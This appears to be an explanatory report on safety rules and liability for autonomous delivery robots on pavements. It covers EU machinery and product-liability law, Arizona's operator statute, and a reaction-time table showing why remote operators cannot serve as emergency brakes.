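The Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery either to operate in an enclosed area or to have devices that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles where these create a risk. A corridor or pavement robot needs the detection devices because the area it works in can't be enclosed.

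The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its own update introduces. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. A complete encounter log therefore helps a manufacturer defend a safe robot, but it can also be used to prove that the manufacturer knew a robot was dangerous.

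### What a remote operator can do

Remote operators see a delivery robot's surroundings through its cameras, according to the City of Boston's guide to these devices. They can't see what the cameras miss, and a gap of 0.40 m is hard to judge from a flat image.

Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* requires only a human agent who "is capable of monitoring or exercising physical control", which could allow one person to look after many robots. The law may therefore require less supervision than press reports on the Arizona lawsuit suggest, since they describe a duty to monitor the robot actively.

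A remote operator responds too late to serve as the emergency brake. Suppose the video takes 0.25 s to arrive, the operator needs 1.0 s to notice the danger and press stop, and the command takes 0.2 s to reach the robot and act on its brakes. The total delay is 1.45 s. The last row of the table adds 4 s for an operator who is looking at another robot when the danger appears.

| Who triggers the stop | Reaction time (s) | Stopping distance from 1 m/s (m) | Distance needed if a person approaches at 1.6 m/s (m) |
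|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.88 |
| An operator watching this robot | 1.45 | 1.95 | 5.87 |
| An operator watching another robot | 5.45 | 5.95 | 16.27 |

Even an operator with instant reflexes would be slower than the robot, because the video and the command alone take 0.45 s. If the connection drops, the operator can't stop the robot, so it has to be able to stop on its own.

Operators are more useful for decisions that can wait a few seconds. They can check an uncertain traffic signal before the robot leaves the kerb, free a stuck robot, or keep a robot still after a collision. In the Arizona case, requiring someone to look through the robot's cameras before it moved again after contact could have prevented the second reversal.

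The Machinery Regulation takes a similar approach to supervision. A remote supervisor may only stop or start the machine or bring it to a safe position, and only when they can see the area around it, directly or by camera. The machine must also alert them to dangerous situations and must not operate while the supervisory function is switched off.

Human judgement can fail too. IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* describes a taxi in Tallinn whose remote driver stopped at a red light, then drove through the junction and caused a collision. The company blamed human error and said its systems had worked normally. Estonian law treats the remote operator as the driver, fully responsible for the vehicle, and regulators also require a safety driver inside each taxi. A pavement robot has no one on board, so it has to make emergency stops using its own sensors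 and brakes.
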